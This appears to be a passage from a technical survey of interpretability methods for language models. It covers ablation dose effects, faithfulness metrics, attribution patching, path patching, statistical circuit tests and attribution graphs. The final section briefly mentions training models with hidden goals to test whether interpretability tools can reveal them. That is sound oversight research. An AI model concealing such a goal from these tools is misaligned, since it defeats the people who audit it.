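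### Backups that were active all along

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components it studied were counteracting the main signal all along, rather than switching on when another component failed, as the word "backup" suggests. Removing the signal also removes what these components respond to, so their counteracting effect disappears, which looks like a repair.

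They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of only switching it off. On their scale, a dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much other components contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

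contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 components the researchers examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the main signal gets weaker. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed 2.1 against the right verdict in the normal model, but up to 3.9 in favor of it when they reversed the main signal.

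Lines fitted to the components' contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted their contributions at the doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If a component switched on at a threshold, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also followed the linear pattern, all with negative slopes.

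The strength of a slope was partly predictable from the weights alone. It had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the component's input weights matched the main neuron's output weights. Comparing the weights takes no forward passes, so it could be a quick way to list components likely to have strong slopes, although it doesn't predict the sign of the slope.

Apart from the name task, all of this evidence comes from one type of question and one answer position. The researchers had also chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They concede that a component with no effect in the normal model could still become active after an ablation, and that their results don't rule this out elsewhere. Either way, single patches on an otherwise intact model are a poor guide to what a component would do if the main route failed.

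### Random and matched replacement inputs

ACDC and attribution patching use a matched partner for each prompt, which in the true-or-false task always gives a dose of −1. If a researcher instead draws replacements at random from an equal mix of true and false statements, about half come from the same class as the original statement and change almost nothing, while the rest reverse the signal. Random resampling therefore needs more runs to measure the same effect precisely.

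Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction for individual pairs. If the main neuron's activation hardly differs between the true and the false statement, even a small shift toward the mean is large relative to that difference.

A matched partner makes every run informative, but only about the features that differ within the pair. If all the prompts in the name task place the repeated name at the same position, patching a head that carries that position has no effect. Patching from random sentences, where the position differs, would reveal the head's role.

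Using one partner for all removed edges also keeps their replacement activations consistent with one another. For example, if a circuit leaves out two heads, the replacement values for both come from the same sentence, such as one about Alice, Bob and Carol. Causal scrubbing can draw these values from different sentences, and researchers disagree about how much such unnatural mixtures add to the test.

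### Why faithfulness scores from different papers don't compare

A ranking doesn't specify which set of edges is sufficient, so it has no faithfulness score. It can also hide the combined effect of many weak edges. If 1,000 edges each add 0.003 to the logit difference, leaving them all out would lower it by 3, most of the 3.56 average on the name task. Researchers therefore pick a cutoff, ablate everything outside the resulting circuit and calculate the circuit's faithfulness. This tests the omitted edges together, but the score depends on how they run the test.

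In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller and two colleagues list six choices involved in measuring a circuit's faithfulness. Researchers must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths, and which values to use as replacements. They also choose the token positions, whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used a different combination.

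Miller and colleagues then retested known circuits under other settings. The original score for the name circuit was 87%, measured by replacing heads outside it with their mean activations, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Several changes shifted this score:

- Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well above 100%. This is a worrying result because the researchers consider this version the closest match to what the circuit's discoverers had claimed.
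- Using activations from other prompts instead of means generally lowered it.
- Replacing activations at every token position also lowered it.
- Averaging over a larger set of reference prompts raised it.
- The score was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the percentage recovered is calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a recovery of 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. The paper that introduced the name circuit averaged the logit differences first, which also gave the lower score in the retest.

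The example also shows how an average can hide poor matches on individual prompts. In the real circuit, scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These very large scores probably come from prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

The other circuits were similarly sensitive. Under edge replacement, the docstring circuit did much better with means than with activations from other prompts. In a task where Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport out of three, replacing the whole model's activations with means reduced accuracy to chance, about 33%. With activations from an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because these activations point to a specific wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0% in this version of the test.

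This also affects the comparison of search methods. On the two tiny compiled transformers, ACDC had done much worse with corrupted activations than with zeros. Miller and colleagues traced one of these failures to an edge that carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so a corrupted activation preserves them, while a zero destroys them. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit when ablating with zeros, but not with corrupted activations, and the scoring had penalized ACDC for leaving it out in the corrupted-activation test. When the reference circuit matched the type of ablation, ACDC and two older methods recovered the circuits of both transformers perfectly.

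In such cases, both scores can be valid because they measure different things. In the name task, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the decision to output a name at all. With mean ablation, that decision is given, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Readers therefore can't conclude much about which circuit is better from a score of 95% in one paper and 87% in another. Comparing them fairly requires testing both with the same prompts, replacements and metric. The shared benchmark of Mueller and colleagues does this, but its ranking applies only to the settings it uses.

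### When a weaker question is enough

Many users don't need a complete explanation. The study of athletes and sports in Pythia-2.8B looked for where the model recalls the sport, not for every part that contributes to the answer. Miller and colleagues accept that the 0% score therefore doesn't refute the study's main claim. An unlabeled circuit can also show whether two prompts use the same components, or where to look first when a model makes a mistake.

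Whether an omission matters depends on how the circuit will be used. If either a or b is enough to complete the task, leaving out a helps someone who wants a small circuit that still works. It is a serious mistake for someone who wants to switch the behavior off, because a still produces the behavior after b is removed. Chen and colleagues describe a related case in which one task uses an edge and another works only without it. If the edge is one input of an OR gate in the first task, a researcher can remove it and both tasks still work.

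Researchers can check a high gradient score with one real patch, but combinations of components that the scores miss are harder to find. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so testing every pair on one prompt takes fewer runs than patching all the model's edges. But there are 487,344 sets of three heads and about 528 million pairs of edges. Causal scrubbing avoids this search because the hypothesis determines which components the test replaces together.

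Causal scrubbing is also imperfect, because errors can cancel and let a false hypothesis pass. It also misses some mistakes that the lower-compute methods catch. Suppose someone adds a third component, c, to the hypothesis and claims that its full value matters, when c has no effect on the output. The test then keeps c unchanged, and the score stays at 100%. ACDC would remove c, and attribution patching would give it a score of zero. The lower-compute methods are better at finding parts that an explanation doesn't need, as long as those parts aren't backups.

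It is also uncertain how much the three lower-compute methods miss in practice, since nobody appears to have compared them all with a complete causal scrubbing hypothesis on a large model. The comparisons so far use circuits found by patching, tiny models with known programs, or backup heads already identified in earlier experiments. They show that ACDC and attribution patching miss certain structures, but not how common those structures are in models whose circuits are still unknown.

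## Cheap search followed by a stricter test

Gradient scores can miss important components, and patching every component of a large model takes too many forward passes. Researchers can combine the two methods by using gradients to choose which components to patch. They can then test the resulting circuit as a whole, either with a reduced version of causal scrubbing or with statistical tests that compare it to random circuits.

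### Filtering with gradients and checking with patches

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* as the first step of such a procedure. The researcher scores all components, then patches them one at a time, starting with the largest absolute score. If a high-scoring component has no real effect, the researcher has wasted only one pass. For a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, patching the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons would take about six minutes at the chip speed assumed earlier, while patching all 2.7 billion would take 31 years.

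Kramár and colleagues compared filters by counting how many passes each one needs to find and check the components with the largest real effects. A perfect ranking needs one pass for each of these components. A single important component far down the list can add many passes, because the researcher has to patch everything above it first. On the single pairs of prompts they tested in Pythia-12B, AtP\* still ranked a small minority of the important components too low.

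Kramár and colleagues also tried filters that use no gradients. One divides the components into random blocks, patches each block as a whole, and then searches the blocks with the largest effects. Another repeats this at several levels, splitting each promising block into three smaller ones. If only one of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neurons mattered, this would find it in about 60 passes. But real behaviors involve many components, and opposite effects within a block can cancel. Attribution patching did much better than these methods. Kramár and colleagues recommend the block method mainly for patching whole layers on a single pair of prompts, where attribution patching's linear estimate may be too inaccurate.

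### A bound on what the filter missed

Even after checking the top of the list, a researcher doesn't know whether an important component is hidden further down. Kramár and colleagues estimate this risk by patching random subsets of components:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random subset that includes each component with probability p.
2. Patch the whole subset in one pass and record the change in the metric.
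3. Repeat this many times. For each component, subtract the average change for subsets without it from the average change for subsets with it.

The difference estimates the component's own effect, since the other components are equally likely to be in either group of subsets. Every pass provides information about all components.

The researcher then looks for an upper limit θ on the effect. The test assumes that the true effect is at least θ and calculates

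t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

A large t makes the assumption implausible. The bound is the smallest θ that the test can reject at the chosen confidence level.

For example, suppose p is 0.03 and the researcher makes 10,000 passes. About 300 subsets contain a given component and about 9,700 don't. If the average change is 2.05 with the component and 2.00 without it, its estimated effect is 0.05. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.023, and the 99% bound on the component's effect is about 0.105.

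The bound for all unchecked components together is the largest of their individual bounds. With many components, some estimates will be high by chance. Among a million components with no effect, the largest estimate would typically be about 4.9 standard errors from zero, which would raise the overall bound in this example to 0.17. Among 2.7 billion, it would be about 6.3, so the bound loosens only slowly as models grow. Quadrupling the number of passes halves the standard error.

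Kramár and colleagues calculated such bounds for the components of Pythia-12B outside the 1,024 highest-ranked. On a single pair of prompts, the procedure found the largest missed effect reasonably early. On a set of many pairs, no large effect had been missed, and the bound kept tightening as they added samples. Calculating the bound for that set also took far fewer passes than checking 1,024 components on every pair.

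The main assumption is that effects roughly add up when many components change together. If components interact in pairs, the estimate is off by a predictable amount:

expected estimate = true effect + p × sum of the component's interactions

A small p therefore keeps the error small. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values performed worse. But even at 0.03, one pass through Chinchilla would involve 81 million neuron replacements, and they tested the method only on models with up to 12 billion parameters.

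If either of two components, a and b, is enough to keep the output at 1, patching a alone has no effect. Patching both lowers the output to 0, but only 3% of the random subsets that contain a also contain b. Under the formula, the estimated effect of a is therefore 0.03 in size, although a and b together have an effect of 1. The bound covers only the individual effect of each missed component, so the search can miss a set of components that back each other up.

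The test also assumes that the measured changes follow a bell-shaped distribution. Kramár and colleagues found that this mostly holds, and they suggest a more robust calculation, which takes more computation, for cases where it doesn't. The bound also applies only to the average effect over all prompts, which is zero for a component that raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half.

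### Path patching

After the filter has narrowed down the components, a researcher can propose how they connect and test the whole proposal. One way to test it is path patching, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which replaces the input only along the paths that the proposal treats as unimportant.

Consider a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs are added to a running sum. Written out with a separate copy of the input for each path, the model computes

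output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. If all four copies are 1, the output is 12. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀, the researcher changes only x₃, for example to 3. The output rises to 52, so the claim is false. Replacing the output of f₀ everywhere would give 56, because f₀'s direct contribution to the final sum would also change.

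The score depends on how much the patched model's loss differs from the original's on each input:

proportion explained = 1 − (average difference under the hypothesis / average difference if no path matters)

The differences are absolute values, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. In this respect, path patching is stricter than causal scrubbing with its usual metric. In the earlier example of a model that adds up a list, the error on individual inputs changed by 1 on average, so path patching's metric would reveal the false claim about the last entry.

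A poor hypothesis can get a high score. If the model is usually right and very confident, replacing its whole input makes the loss very large, and almost any hypothesis looks good by comparison. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using a different baseline, either the loss of a uniform guess or the loss of a guess based on how often each answer occurs.

They tested the standard explanation of induction heads on a two-layer model, with 100,000 texts and a baseline in which all paths through the two induction heads receive another text. The first version of their hypothesis used only the most direct paths. The second also let the first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position, or about the previous token in the case of the keys:

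| Claim | Direct paths | First revision |
|---|---|---|
| Value input | 64% | 86% |
| Query input | 49% | 73% |
| Key input | 53% | 56% |
| All together | 28% | 49% |

The revision hardly improved the key claim because it also excluded tokens before the previous one. Those tokens apparently carry useful information, so the researchers included longer matches in the next version. Path patching can also help with such revisions by showing which paths account for the error on a particular text.

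Path patching doesn't show what information the paths carry. In the three-digit example, it could confirm that the first digit reaches the output through A, but not that A encodes whether the digit exceeds 3. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares language models trained in different languages, calls path patching the most widely accepted technique in the field but says that, on its own, it only identifies important heads.

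### Other ways to shorten the full test

Researchers who want to test what each component represents could instead limit the number of inputs in causal scrubbing. A program could keep only 50 versions of a component and give each later component one with the required value, if there is one, rather than computing a new version for every path.

For the dense hypothesis about GPT-2 small, this would take about as much compute as 100 forward passes, half of them for the random inputs, instead of 160 billion. The test would no longer check that later components tolerate independent replacements, because many of them would receive the same replacement. It is unknown how many more false explanations would pass.

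A program can also run fewer forward passes by using the same random input for everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis, as path patching does. If the hypothesis is a chain of 12 heads, each scrubbed output then mixes two inputs instead of 13.

Sharing the input means giving up the claim that the unimportant components don't matter in combination. For example, two components might both output 0 on some inputs and both output 1 on the rest, and a later component might check whether they agree. If both replacements come from the same input, they still agree, so the replacement has no effect. With separate inputs, they would disagree on about half of draws if 0 and 1 are equally common. It is debatable whether this should count against the hypothesis, since the components never disagree in normal use.

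### Statistical tests of a finished circuit

A circuit's faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, address this with a set of statistical tests. Three of them check whether a circuit has the properties of an ideal one:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The test allows any share between 40% and 60%.
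- **Independence:** After the circuit's removal, the rest of the model should have no information about the task. Its performance on individual inputs should therefore be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** Every edge should matter. For comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges, which presumably does nothing. An edge of the circuit is superfluous if removing it clearly has less effect than the top tenth of these harmless removals.

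Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits that a compiler had built into small transformers and to four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

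The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges had a significant effect. Either way, no circuit from a trained model passed all three tests.

These circuits failed the equivalence test by a wide margin. The name circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. However, the test counts how often a circuit does better, not by how much. It would fail a circuit that is very slightly worse on every input and pass one that is far better on half of them and far worse on the rest.

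A circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests because there is too little data. Both tests treat the circuit as ideal unless there is strong evidence against it. With ten prompts, a circuit that outperformed the model on only two would still pass the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often bad circuits pass.

The minimality results are more directly useful. The researchers removed about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Automated searches were scored against these circuits, so they may have lost points for leaving out edges that don't matter.

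Two less strict tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. All four circuits from trained models did much better than chance. The name and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For the induction and docstring circuits, this was true only for random circuits containing up to about 30% of the edges. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model.

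When the researchers replaced activations with those from matched prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the complete model on the name and Greater-Than tasks. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

These tests avoid branching because each circuit needs only one pass per prompt. The software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one Nvidia A5000, a workstation graphics card, though only on GPT-2 small and smaller models. On a model with 70 billion parameters, comparing a circuit with 100 random ones on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would take about an hour on the accelerator assumed earlier. Testing minimality would take about eight days, assuming 10,000 comparison edges, as for the two GPT-2 circuits, and two passes per edge and prompt.

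### Comparing a finding with random networks

Comparing a finished circuit with a random one is useful, but it doesn't show whether the search method would find a convincing circuit in any network. To test this, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose running the same method on networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many locations without correcting for chance findings.

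In the proposed test, the researcher runs the whole search on the trained model and on B randomized copies, and scores each resulting explanation. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A cutoff of 0.01 requires at least 99 networks. The amount of compute therefore depends mostly on the search method. Scoring all the edges of a Chinchilla-sized model with attribution patching on 50 prompts takes about 15 seconds, so 20 repetitions would take about five minutes, compared with 44 years for ACDC.

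Méloux and colleagues tested the idea on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, rather than on circuits. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on randomized copies of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomized copies. If we had compared the probes only with chance, we would have counted all of these layers as discoveries.

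Conmy and colleagues had already run a similar check for circuits. They shuffled a model's weights and found that ACDC could no longer produce a good circuit. Repeating this with many networks would make it a proper statistical test.

Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that the data often don't determine a single explanation. For example, testing on more prompts or against more random networks won't distinguish between two circuits that each contain only one of two backup routes. The researcher has to run a test that separates them, such as checking what happens when both routes fail, and report how much uncertainty remains. Causal scrubbing involves more such tests than a faithfulness score does, but it can't guarantee a single explanation either.

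### Attribution graphs for production models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different kind of search in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It produces attribution graphs, which describe single features, such as "Texas", instead of whole heads or layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It has far more units than the model has neurons (30 million units for Claude 3.5 Haiku), but only a few are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the researchers copy the attention weights and rescaling factors from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's.

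With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Features also affect one another linearly, so the program can calculate each effect directly with backward passes. It then removes the features with little influence, and people group and label the rest.

The corrections hide much of the mismatch between the substitute and the original model. Without them, the substitute for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The error terms have no interpretation, so the graph leaves whatever passes through them unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends to a certain token. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are mostly successes.

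Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as expected. When the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows "Texas" features leading to "Austin". Replacing these features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence about what the features represent, which ACDC doesn't test.

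However, such interventions cover a few selected groups of features on selected prompts. They don't replace everything outside the graph at once, as causal scrubbing would, so they could easily miss a second route to the same answer.

The labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, found apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. The interventions therefore matter more than the labels, and researchers could run more of them with the same compute. Kramár and colleagues point out that with some sparse autoencoders, only 10 to 20 features are active for every 500 neurons, which leaves 20 to 50 times fewer components to patch.

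### Training models with small circuits

Another way to reduce the computation is to change the model instead of the test. The quotation-mark circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers has nine edges and only a few paths, so a full causal scrubbing test of it would need very few passes per output.

Gao and colleagues used a simpler test. They searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every node outside it was set to its mean activation. This tests everything the circuit leaves out together, but less strictly than resampling does.

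The main reason to train sparse models is that they provide complete examples of how a transformer can perform a task. One objection is that they are too inefficient for real work. A dense model may also solve the same task differently, which researchers would have to test separately, for instance by looking for the sparse model's circuit in the dense one.

### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

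Some researchers question whether faithfulness is the right goal. Shlegeris came to prefer practical tasks after his experience with causal scrubbing, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team argued that attempts at complete explanations had progressed too slowly, and that researchers without a measurable goal can easily fool themselves. Earlier in 2025, it had reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, a result that a good faithfulness score would not have predicted.

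Méloux and colleagues give a more philosophical reason. They treat an explanation as a simplified model for predicting or controlling a system, so the right explanation depends on what someone wants to do. They also note that a test of performance on a defined task has a definite answer, unlike the search for a single true circuit.

A practical test can replace a very large number of forward passes with a single comparison. For example, if a circuit is supposed to help remove an unwanted behavior, a researcher can edit the model and measure whether the behavior disappears. Researchers can use the same test to compare interpretability with simpler methods, such as additional training.

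But success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is correct. The probes on randomized copies of BERT classified film reviews about as well as those on the trained model, although the copies had learned nothing about reviews. That may not matter to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but anyone who wants to predict how the model will act in a new situation needs to know whether the model uses what the probe has found.

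Practical tests also need cases where the right answer is known. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and check whether a method reveals it, but a method that works on such a model may fail on one that acquired its goal differently. An edit may also remove a behavior on every test prompt but leave a backup mechanism that produces it on other prompts. Finding that backup would require the joint interventions that practical tests are meant to avoid.
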